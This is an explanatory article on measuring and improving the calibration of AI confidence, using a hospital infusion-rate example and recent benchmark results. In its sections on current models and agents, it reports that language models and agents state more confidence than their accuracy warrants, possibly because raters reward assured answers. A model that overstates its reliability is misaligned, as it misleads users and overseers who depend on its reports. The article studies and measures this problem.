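Confidence signals from real models show the same trade-off. Ghosh and colleagues compared three such signals on 842 questions, after adjusting the stated confidence labels to match observed accuracy. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement between repeated answers (0.033 against 0.068), but only half the resolution and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). Stated confidence stayed close to the models' average accuracy, much like the system that always reports 0.82.

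### Discrimination

Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct outputs from wrong ones, regardless of the absolute confidence values. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

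Pairing each of the example's 82 correct outputs with each of its 18 wrong ones gives 1,476 pairs. The correct output has the higher confidence in 648 pairs, the two are tied in 660, and the wrong output has the higher confidence in 168. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (648 + 330) ÷ 1,476, or about 0.66.

| Measure | Reports 0.95 or 0.70 | Always reports 0.82 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.03 | 0 |
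| Reliability | 0.0015 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.0096 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.1476 | 0.1476 |
| Brier score | 0.1395 | 0.1476 |
| AUROC | 0.66 | 0.50 |

Confidence gets its evidential weight from discrimination. The weight of a confidence value is the rate at which it appears on correct outputs divided by the rate at which it appears on wrong ones. A confidence of 0.95 appears on 54 of the 82 correct outputs and 6 of the 18 wrong ones, so its weight is about 2. The weight of 0.70 is about 0.5, which makes it mild evidence of an error. If the system reported 0.82 for every output, that value would have a weight of exactly 1. The weights would be the same if the system reported 0.095 and 0.070 instead of 0.95 and 0.70, although those numbers would be useless as probabilities.

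AUROC can depend heavily on how engineers obtain the confidence. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tested a small model, Gemma 3 4B, on trivia questions. The AUROC was 0.55 for the model's stated confidence, 0.70 for a measure based on token probabilities, and 0.81 for a probe. A hospital that could see only the stated confidence would miss most of the available information.

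### How bins affect calibration error

In the worked example, ten equal bins and two equal bins give the same ECE because no group is underconfident. If 31 of the 40 outputs at 0.70 had been correct, that group would be underconfident by 0.075, while the other would be overconfident by 0.05. Ten bins would keep the groups separate and give an ECE of 0.06. Two bins, split at 0.5, would put all 100 outputs together. Their average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.85, so ECE would be zero.

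Very narrow bins create the opposite problem. If every output had its own bin, the accuracy in each bin would be 0 or 1, and even perfectly calibrated outputs with a confidence of 0.90 would have an ECE of 0.18. Engineers need bins because there are few marked outputs for each of the many values confidence can take.

Stated confidence clusters at a few round numbers, so a small change in bin boundaries can move many outputs at once. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) measured GPT-5.2 on a set of multiple-choice exam questions and found that switching between 10 and 20 bins changed ECE by up to about 13% in relative terms. Michael and colleagues gave a confidence of exactly 1 its own bin to keep claims of certainty separate from values such as 0.95.

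The choice of bins doesn't always affect the conclusions. When *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) recalculated ECE with 5 to 25 bins, the values changed somewhat, but the models remained much less well calibrated in other languages than in English. A large difference between systems may well remain when the bins change. A claim that ECE is below 0.02 needs more care and should state the bins used. The Brier score and AUROC need no bins, though splitting the Brier score into its components usually does.

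### Temperature scaling

If confidence is consistently too high, engineers can correct it without retraining the model. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides all of the network's logits by the same positive number T, called the temperature. Logits are the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. A temperature above 1 spreads the probabilities more evenly, which lowers the confidence in the top option. Engineers choose the T that best fits a separate set of outputs marked correct or wrong.

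When Guo and colleagues applied the method to an image classifier with 110 layers, ECE fell from 16.5% to 1.3%. The classifier's predictions stayed the same, because dividing all the scores by one positive number preserves their order. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that the method is the only one in a broad class, the linear scalers, that always leaves predictions unchanged. They also show that log-probabilities work as well as logits if engineers have them for all the options.

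We can apply temperature scaling to the hospital's numbers by treating each confidence as the probability of "correct" in a choice between "correct" and "wrong". The best temperature for the 100 outputs is about 1.29, which lowers 0.95 to about 0.91 and 0.70 to about 0.66. ECE falls from 0.03 to about 0.02 and the Brier score from 0.1395 to about 0.1387. But the 0.70 group was already calibrated, and its new confidence of 0.66 is too low, because a single parameter adjusts both groups. Platt scaling, an older method with a second parameter, could set the values to exactly 0.90 and 0.70, which would bring ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.1380.

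The same 18 rates would still be wrong, and AUROC would still be 0.66. With more than two options, temperature scaling can change which of two outputs has the higher confidence, so AUROC may shift, but the answers don't change. By contrast, raising the temperature setting while a language model generates text changes the probabilities it samples from and can change the answer.

Mattei and Loureiro show that if the marked outputs contain no errors, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which turns every confidence into 100%. This could easily happen to the hospital, because a model that is right for 99.9% of orders has about a 61% chance of making no errors in 500 test orders. One remedy they mention is to forbid temperatures below 1, which prevents the adjustment from raising confidence. The method also assumes that the marked outputs resemble those the system will produce later.

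### Why calibration does not settle individual cases

In the earlier example, 28 of the 40 outputs with a confidence of 0.70 are correct. If 20 of those outputs were for adults, with 19 correct, and 20 were for children, with 9 correct, the group as a whole would still be perfectly calibrated, but accuracy would be 95% for the adults and 45% for the children. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives a similar example in which people with a calibrated cancer risk of 60% include one subgroup where everyone has cancer and another where only 20% do.

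They measure this problem with grouping loss, which comes from a different split of the Brier score:

Brier score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

Calibration loss is the same as the reliability term. Grouping loss is the average squared difference between the accuracy at a given confidence and each case's own probability of being correct. Irreducible loss remains if the outcome is partly random even when we know everything about the case. If we treat the accuracies for adults and children as their true probabilities, the difference between them contributes 0.4 × 0.25², or 0.025, to the grouping loss, which is more than 16 times the calibration loss of 0.0015.

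Other differences, such as those between drugs, could add to the loss, so 0.025 is a lower bound. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate such bounds by dividing cases with similar confidence into regions and comparing their accuracy. They correct for wide bins, which inflate the loss. They found grouping loss in modern image and language networks, particularly when the test data differed from the training data. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the method to answers from language models.

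There is no irreducible loss for an infusion rate, because the order and the proposed rate determine whether the rate matches the formula. So all of the Brier score that recalibration cannot remove, 0.1380 in the example, is grouping loss. A program that did the multiplication could remove it by separating correct rates from wrong ones.

Without such a check, somebody has to decide which frequency applies to the output at hand. For a child's order written at night, it could be the 82% accuracy across all orders, the 70% across orders with a confidence of 0.70, or the 45% across children's orders within that second group. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. A narrower class fits the case better but contains fewer test results, and the narrowest contains only the order itself. Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that estimating every case's true probability is generally impossible,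 so researchers instead look for guarantees about subgroups. The hospital could check calibration separately for children, for each drug and for the night shift if it had enough marked orders in each group.

Grünwald notes that weather forecasters can predict well without knowing the exact probability of rain given every measurement of air pressure and temperature. For many decisions, an average over similar days is enough. But he shows that a prediction that leaves out a variable is reliable only for decisions whose consequences do not depend on that variable. If overdoses do more harm to children than to adults, the 0.70 is not reliable for the hospital's decision, because it leaves out age. Of the 12 wrong rates in that group, 11 are for children.

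## How well calibrated current models are

Most language models that researchers tested in 2025 and 2026 reported more confidence than their accuracy justified. The excess ranged from almost nothing, for the strongest reasoning models on one set of questions, to 46 percentage points for agents halfway through long research tasks.

In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that modern image classifiers were more accurate than older ones but reported confidence well above their accuracy. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues found that large language models could give fairly well-calibrated probabilities when asked in a suitable format. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that GPT-4's token probabilities closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions after the text-prediction stage of training, but the match was much worse after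 post-training. Michael and colleagues suggest that post-training may also inflate the confidence a model states in words, because people who rate answers may prefer assured ones.

### Hard questions and easy questions

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions, and registered their analysis plan in advance. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%.

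The nine-point gap depends on the mix of questions. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law-school entrance exam, where their average accuracy was 58.6%. They were also overconfident when judging ready-made answers, about half of which were deliberately false. All but the smallest model reported too little confidence on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for the models.

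Psychologists have found the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. It appears whenever confidence falls less than accuracy as questions get harder. If accuracy falls from 95% on easy questions to 60% on hard ones, while confidence falls only from 90% to 80%, the model is underconfident by 5 percentage points on the easy questions and overconfident by 20 on the hard ones.

Researchers need a measure of difficulty to study the effect properly, but a question that is hard for people may be easy for a model. Michael and colleagues therefore built a test called LifeEval. The model receives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, guesses the age at death, and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculate the real probability from US life tables and define difficulty by how often the best possible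 guess would succeed. A sensible guess for a man who has reached 80 will almost always be within 20 years, but even the best guess given only the person's sex will usually be off by more than a year.

For the one-year margin, the models stated an average confidence of 34.2%, but their guesses had only a 9.6% chance of being right. For the 20-year margin, they stated 80.5% and the real figure was 92.0%. The five reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did much better than the other six:

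| LifeEval, all margins | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Average chance of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with the real probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Confidence values that are multiples of 5% | 61.1% | 91.4% |

The two groups guessed about equally well, so the difference comes almost entirely from the confidence they stated. The improvement is real, but reasoning may not be the only cause, because the second group includes small and old models such as Claude Haiku 3, which stated 79.8% confidence on average and had a 53.0% chance of being right.

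LifeEval covers one narrow kind of question, and the models may have seen the life tables in training. In the other tests, the researchers kept only questions to which every model gave a usable answer. This left 86 of the 230 law-school puzzles, and the discarded ones may have been harder.

If the hospital's model shows the same effect, subtracting nine points from every reported confidence would not fix it. Confidence in routine orders would fall further below where it should be, and confidence in unusual ones could still be too high.

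### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 newer models on 200 multiple-choice questions, which they kept private so that no developer could train on them. There were 50 questions of each of four types: spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model answered the whole set three times.

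Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier score, 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always reports 25% confidence has an expected score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25², or 0.1875. Five of the 15 models scored worse than that.

A model can score slightly above the 0.1875 baseline and still be well calibrated. For example, a model that was right 70% of the time and always reported 70% would be perfectly calibrated but score 0.21. A score of 0.367 is too high for a well-calibrated model, because the uncertainty term can never exceed 0.25. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's confidence values were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and many of the high values were for wrong answers.

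One human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105, practically equal to the best models. The volunteer answered 70.5% of the questions correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 82.7%. If each had reported that percentage as the confidence for every answer, the volunteer would have scored 0.208 and Gemini 0.143. Varying the confidence from answer to answer cut the volunteer's score by about half and Gemini's by just over a quarter. On these figures, the volunteer's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than Gemini's did, and Gemini reached a similar score by answering more questions correctly.

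A second volunteer might have done much better or much worse, so the result does not show how models compare with people in general. One author wrote all the questions, and 200 questions are too few for a difference of 0.002 between two scores to be meaningful.

The larger differences are more informative. In every family, the larger model of a generation scored better than the smaller one. GPT-5 improved from 0.141 with little reasoning to 0.117 with the standard amount, but more reasoning brought no further gain (0.121). Newer models were not always better, since Flash-Lite was among Google's most recent at the time. When the best models were miscalibrated on the unknowable questions, they were underconfident, which is the safer error. They reported about 25% confidence but were right more often than that.

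### Guessing when the model lacks the answer

A model can also deal with uncertainty by declining to answer. AA-Omniscience, a test from the company Artificial Analysis, measures how often models do so when they lack the answer. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe it, the original test has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Its best-known result is the "hallucination rate":

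hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

The denominator is the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, so the rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it should have admitted that it did not know.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives results for the current version of the test. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. GPT-6.2 Astra is second in accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2's two figures imply that it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly, is therefore about 12 ÷ 21, or 57%. Google's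 Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4% each.

LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. A model of that size cannot store many facts, but it can get a low rate by declining to answer most questions.

The rate can also make two equally safe models look very different. Suppose two models each give 5 wrong answers to the same 100 questions. If one answers 45 correctly and declines 50, its rate is 5 ÷ 55, or 9%. If the other answers 90 correctly and declines 5, its rate is 5 ÷ 10, or 50%.

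Progress on this measure has been fast. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had reduced the rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra without any loss of accuracy. Those figures are not comparable with newer scores, because in October Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones.

None of these figures is a calibration error, because the test does not record the models' confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It reports 100% confidence on 60 and gets them all right, then reports 25% on each of the other 40 and gets 10 right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its hallucination rate is 100% because it gave wrong answers to all 30 questions it failed instead of declining them. If it had declined all 40, its hallucination rate would have been zero and its calibration would still have been perfect.

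A low hallucination rate would give mild reassurance that the infusion system outputs "weight missing", as the specification requires, when an order has no recorded weight. It would not help a nurse interpret a confidence figure of 97% beside a proposed infusion rate.

### Agents on long tasks

An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, for example by searching the web or running commands. Its confidence has to account for steps it has not taken yet, and so far researchers have found large errors in agents' confidence estimates.

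Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked three models to estimate their chance of success before attempting command-line tasks. On the easier of two test sets, GLM-5.2, a large model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and two small models overestimated theirs by 22 and 38. On the harder set, all three lowered their estimates, but their success rates fell further, so the gaps grew by two or three points, which is another example of the hard-easy effect. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both predicted success with 88% confidence, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

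Stronger models were also overconfident about programming tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 35%, 22% and 27% of tasks respectively. All three overestimated their chances of success, whether they made the estimate before or after the work.

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave five models difficult research questions that take many web searches to answer, and collected a confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. Halfway through, the average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the attempts eventually succeeded. The expected calibration error was 0.46, the same as the gap between those two figures. This means confidence was too high in practically every bin, because any underconfident bins would have made the calibration error larger than the gap. By the end, average confidence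 had fallen to 65%, still more than twice the success rate.

Discrimination changed much more than calibration. At the halfway point, stated confidence ranked a successful attempt above a failed one only about 60% of the time, and measures based on token probabilities did no better. At the last step, stated confidence ranked them correctly 85% of the time.

Li and colleagues attribute much of this change to agents switching from one line of search to another. For one question, an agent had to find a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors and reported 70% confidence. Its confidence fell to 55% as it tried other searches, then rose to 85% when it found the right person. The initial 70% had little bearing on the final answer because it applied to a search the agent soon gave up. In one of the three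 test sets, 87% of attempts included at least one such switch.

Failures were easier to predict in command-line tasks. Halfway through these tasks, discrimination was between 66% and 78%, depending on the model. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because commands alter files, which makes it harder for an agent to recover from an early mistake.

The agent's final confidence was useful for detecting failed research attempts. Flagging every finished attempt with a confidence below 90 would catch 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged attempts would be real failures. The other 24% of failures had a confidence of 90 or more. Restarting attempts that ended with low confidence also produced more correct answers than interrupting the agent when its confidence dropped partway through, for a similar number of steps.

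Li and colleagues could test only models with openly available parameters, because they needed the token probabilities. The results may not hold for the best models of late 2026, which succeed at many more tasks. If confidence stayed the same, a higher success rate would narrow the gap between the two.

### Correctness and confidence inside the network

Evidence from inside the network suggests that models have some information about which of their answers are likely to be right, but that the confidence figures they write reflect it poorly. Their overconfidence therefore doesn't seem to come from a complete lack of this information.

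Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had each model answer the same questions 50 times and trained a probe to predict, from the network's activations, how often the model would be right. In one model, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy. They trained a second probe to predict the confidence the model would state.

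The weights of a probe define a direction in the space of activations, and the further the activations lie in that direction, the higher the probe's estimate. Miao and Ungar compared the directions of the two probes by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. The similarity was below 0.04 in every layer, so activity that raised the stated confidence had almost no connection with activity that indicated a correct answer. Stated confidence can still reflect more than the token probabilities, as Kumaran and colleagues found, without being a good guide to correctness.

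The directions for high confidence and high accuracy had a similarity of up to 0.26 when the model only rated its chance of solving a problem, but as low as −0.63 when it also solved the problem in the same response. A developer might therefore get better confidence ratings by asking for them in a separate run.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) traces inflated stated confidence to a small set of network components, mostly in the middle and later layers. The researchers took questions that a model had answered wrongly but with high confidence, replaced the wrong answer with the right one, and asked for the confidence again. In some cases the model became much less confident in the right answer than it had been in its own wrong one, and the researchers identified the components by comparing the activations in these cases. Fewer than 0.6% of the network's internal connections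 accounted for most of the effect, and removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the model's preference for high numbers over low ones.

Both groups then tried steering, which means adding a chosen list of numbers to the activations while the model runs. Miao and Ungar used the first probe to estimate the model's accuracy on each question and steered the stated confidence towards that estimate. Zhao and colleagues applied one fixed correction to every answer.

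| Method and model | Calibration error before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Steering towards a probe's estimate, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Same, Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Same, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |
| One correction for all answers, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.570 | 0.020 |
| Same, Qwen2.5 3B | 0.492 | 0.111 |

These large reductions do not mean that the models improved as much at spotting their errors. For Llama 3.2 3B, the Brier score fell by about 0.33, from 0.495 to 0.161. The reliability part of the score cannot be smaller than the square of the calibration error, and 0.57² is about 0.32. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from lowering confidence to match the model's poor accuracy, and very little came from separating right answers from wrong ones.

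Miao and Ungar's method does distinguish between questions, but it probes the model before the model begins to answer. It can therefore estimate that the model will get a difficult question right 60% of the time, but it cannot identify which attempts will be wrong. Both methods also need access to the network's internals, and neither group tested a model near the size of the leading ones.

### Training models to report better confidence

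Developers can also train a model to state confidence that better matches its accuracy. A common method is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The reward is one point for a correct answer, minus the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). Because this penalty is the Brier score of a single answer, the model's reward is highest on average when it states its true chance of being right.

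In practice, the method can bring a model's average confidence closer to its accuracy while leaving its confidence in individual answers uninformative. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics problems. Its calibration error fell, but its discrimination did not improve. Between an easier test and a harder one, its accuracy dropped by 39.1% but its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

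They explain this by the values that the model tries during training. Before it began, fewer than 5% of the answers had a confidence below 0.5, even though many were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model produces. For a given answer, the training signal for each confidence value is

signal = probability of stating the value × (its expected reward − the average expected reward)

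If the model states "30%" for one answer in a thousand, training provides very little signal in favour of that value, even when 30% is exactly right. Training mostly moves the model between a few high values, such as 95% and 85%, which can be enough to correct the average stated confidence.

Wang and colleagues address this by first training the model on a wide range of confidence values. They collect 50 answers to each question and assign each answer a target confidence halfway between the success rate on that question and the answer's own result, counted as 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If the model solved a problem in 30 of 50 attempts, the target is 0.8 for its correct answers and 0.3 for its wrong ones, so the average target still matches the success rate of 0.6. They then choose examples so that every target value appears equally often. The model learns only the low confidence from the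 wrong answers, not the faulty reasoning. After this training, five reinforcement learning methods all produced lower calibration errors and better discrimination across 16 sets of test questions, with about the same accuracy.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) applied a similar reward to agents. At every step, a small model gave its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed, and training scored that figure against the result. On simulated household tasks, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing the agent's success rate.

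Some of the trained model's apparent foresight came from the number of steps so far and the length of the output. In recordings of three kinds of task, training raised discrimination from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85, but a formula that used only those two factors scored between 0.79 and 0.86. After Hathidara removed their influence, the trained model scored 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, so only a modest signal remained on two of the three kinds of task.

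Hathidara also compared attempts at the same task. The trained agent could identify from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much less able to distinguish successful attempts at a task from failed ones. A hospital using such a system might learn that children's orders are risky but still not know which of the proposed rates for children are wrong.

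## Whether calibrated confidence can support a safety claim

Current models are often overconfident, but a hospital with enough marked orders can correct the average excess. Suppose it has done so, and the infusion system now prints "99% confident" beside a rate. An engineer who wanted to use that figure in the safety case could argue like this:

1. The system reports confidence c for the output.
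2. The confidence is calibrated, so a fraction c of the outputs that carry it are correct.
3. The calibration holds for the orders the system meets in use, including the hazardous ones.
4. An error rate of 1 − c is tolerable.

Therefore the nurse may start the pump at the proposed rate.

If all four premises are true, they justify a policy of acting on outputs with confidence c, but they do not show that this particular rate is correct. The argument could still support the safety claim, because the hospital's target also limits how often errors occur across many orders, to at most one dangerous setting in 100,000. However, the premises are difficult to establish.

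The hospital can easily confirm that the system prints a confidence number, though it has to keep the model version, the prompt and the method of computing confidence fixed. Calibration is harder to confirm because the hospital can only estimate it from a sample. If the hospital checks 300 outputs that were given 99% confidence and finds 3 wrong, the observed error rate is exactly the expected 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

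### Calibrated overall but wrong for children

Suppose the hospital has marked far more outputs. The system gave 99% confidence to 10,000 orders, and exactly 100 of the proposed rates are wrong, so its calibration is exact. But 200 of the orders were for children, and 40 of the errors are among them.

| Orders at 99% confidence | Number | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 200 | 40 | 80% |
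| Everyone else | 9,800 | 60 | 99.4% |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 99% |

A nurse on the children's ward sees the same 99% confidence as everyone else, but one in five of the rates for children is wrong. A modest test could easily miss this, because a random sample of 500 of these outputs would contain about five errors, as expected at 99% confidence, and only about ten children's orders.

The overall error rate also depends on the mix of patients. If the hospital opened a second children's ward and children's orders rose from 2% to 10% of the total, the error rate at 99% confidence would rise from 1% to about 2.6% without any change to the model.

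Checking children's orders separately would show that the model's confidence on them should be 80%. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) proposes such tests, but they find problems only in groups that someone thought to define. The errors might be concentrated in orders for children under two, or in orders for one drug from one clinic.

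### Which error rate is tolerable

At 99% confidence, the engineer is asking the hospital to accept that 1% of rates will be wrong, or two a day if there are 200 daily orders. Some of those errors would be harmless. If one wrong rate in ten were dangerous, the hospital's target would allow one wrong rate in 10,000, so the system would need a calibrated confidence of 99.99%. Models that report mostly round numbers may never produce that value.

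The figure 1 − c also counts every error equally. Suppose half of the wrong rates for children are dangerous, but one in twenty of those for other patients. The 10,000 orders would then include 20 dangerous rates for children and 3 for everyone else. The total of 23 is 230 times the target, and children account for 87% of the dangerous rates but 2% of the orders.

### Acting only on high-confidence outputs

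The hospital can use selective prediction, where the system acts only on outputs whose confidence passes a threshold, and refer the rest to a pharmacist. Participation is the share of orders the system acts on, and selective risk is the error rate among those orders.

In the earlier example of 100 outputs, 18 were wrong. If the system acted only on the 60 with a confidence of 0.95, participation would be 60% and selective risk 10%, because 6 of the 60 were wrong. A threshold is useful only if confidence separates correct outputs from wrong ones well, but the confidence doesn't have to be calibrated, since the engineer measures the error rate above the threshold directly.

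To set the threshold, the engineer tries many candidates on a set of marked orders. For each one, a program counts the accepted outputs and the errors among them, then computes an upper bound on the true error rate. The usual choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound, the highest error rate at which that few errors or fewer would still occur at least 5% of the time. For 3 errors among 1,000 accepted outputs, it is about 0.8%. The engineer then picks the most permissive threshold whose bound is within the target. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses a rule of this type and argues that users should be able to set the error rate for the answers they receive, because raising average accuracy through filtering isn't enough.

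*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested such thresholds on three small models and a set of school science questions, with a target error rate of at most 10%. It compared one threshold for all questions with separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard ones.

| | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
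|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate if the model answers everything | 12.6% | 17.6% | 22.3% |
| One threshold: participation | 84.9% | 69.5% | 29.4% |
| One threshold: selective risk | 7.0% | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Group thresholds: participation | 47.8% | 47.5% | 8.4% |
| Group thresholds: selective risk | 1.8% | 2.0% | 2.5% |

On average, the single threshold met the target comfortably. But when the researchers changed the mix of easy and hard questions after setting it, the threshold broke the 10% limit in up to 47% of trials, which is the problem of the second children's ward. Group thresholds avoided most violations, but the models answered far fewer questions. Part of the reduction in violations may come from greater caution, because the researchers sorted questions into difficulty groups by the model's own confidence. The single threshold still failed when they based the groups on another model's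 scores.

Even when the mix did not change, the single threshold exceeded the limit in 9% to 11% of trials, although the method is supposed to allow only 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set of about 586 questions, but a Clopper–Pearson bound is valid at any sample size if the threshold is fixed in advance. A more likely explanation is that they chose the most permissive of 100 candidate thresholds on the same data they used for the bound, then measured the error rate on another fairly small sample. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the risk of a threshold chosen from calibration data as a separate statistical question. A simple remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of marked orders and compute the bound on another.

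### How many error-free cases a bound requires

With a fixed threshold, the best possible test result is no errors at all. Suppose each accepted output is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that n outputs contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out an error rate of p or more with 95% confidence, the engineer needs this probability to be at most δ = 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δ

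Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(δ). Because ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(δ) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For small p, this is roughly 3 ÷ p. An error rate of 1% requires 299 error-free cases, 0.1% requires 2,995, and the hospital's target of one in 100,000 requires about 300,000.

If a single error occurs, showing that the error rate is below 1% takes 473 cases instead of 299. A system also has to be much better than this target to have a good chance of passing. With a true error rate of 0.5%, it would complete 299 cases without an error only 22% of the time.

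The hospital would need these counts for each group it wants a bound for. With four children's orders a day, collecting 299 would take about 75 days, and 2,995 about two years. If the hospital wanted the bounds for five groups to hold together with 95% confidence, it could allow each bound a 1% chance of failure instead of 5% (the Bonferroni correction). Each group would then need 459 error-free cases for a 1% error rate. The orders must also be independent, because 300 orders for the same ten patients would provide much less information than 300 independent orders.

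### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed in the 1990s, gives a set of possible answers instead of a single answer with a confidence score. The set is larger when the model is less certain. The split version works with an already trained model. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes its steps for a classifier.

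Suppose the infusion system has to read the dose from a doctor's handwritten order and computes a probability for each possible reading. The hospital wants the set to contain the right reading 95% of the time, so the permitted miss rate α is 0.05.

1. The engineer sets aside n marked orders that played no part in training, say 199.
2. For each one, a program computes a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right reading. High scores mean bad mistakes.
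3. The program sorts the scores and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is the 190th smallest. Suppose it is 0.92.
4. For a new order, the set contains every reading with a probability of at least 1 − 0.92, or 0.08.

If the model assigns probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 to doses of 5, 0.5 and 50, the set contains only 5. If the probabilities are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, it contains all three doses.

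The set is guaranteed to contain the right answer with probability at least 1 − α, however poor the model is. This follows from how the scores rank. If the new order is of the same kind as the 199 marked ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 positions in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% probability of being among the lowest 190.

Cases are "of the same kind" if they are exchangeable, meaning that the joint probability of the data would be the same in any order. This is slightly weaker than requiring independent draws from one distribution, but a new order form, a new drug or a new group of junior doctors could break it. *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures* (2023) set thresholds on ordinary photographs so that 90% of prediction sets would contain the right label, then reused those thresholds on altered image datasets. The share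 of prediction sets containing the right label, called coverage, consistently fell below 90%.

#### Coverage is an average

The guarantee is an average over all the sets, but the hospital would act only on sets with a single reading. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 orders produce sets with several readings, and each of these sets includes the right one. The other 500 produce a single reading, which is wrong in 50 cases. Coverage is 95%, as guaranteed, but the relevant figure for a decision to act is the selective risk, the error rate among the orders the hospital acts on, which is 10%.

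The coverage guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, point out that a clinic would normally calibrate once and then use the result for many patients. They classified images of colon tissue with a coverage target of 90%. With 10 calibration images, 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below 85%. With 200 images, such shortfalls disappeared.

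We can predict the 19% from the method. With 10 images and a 90% target, the threshold is the largest of the ten scores. Coverage is below 85% if all ten scores fall in the lowest 85% of possible scores, which has probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) proposes a different guarantee that remains useful with little data, at the risk of overly cautious sets.

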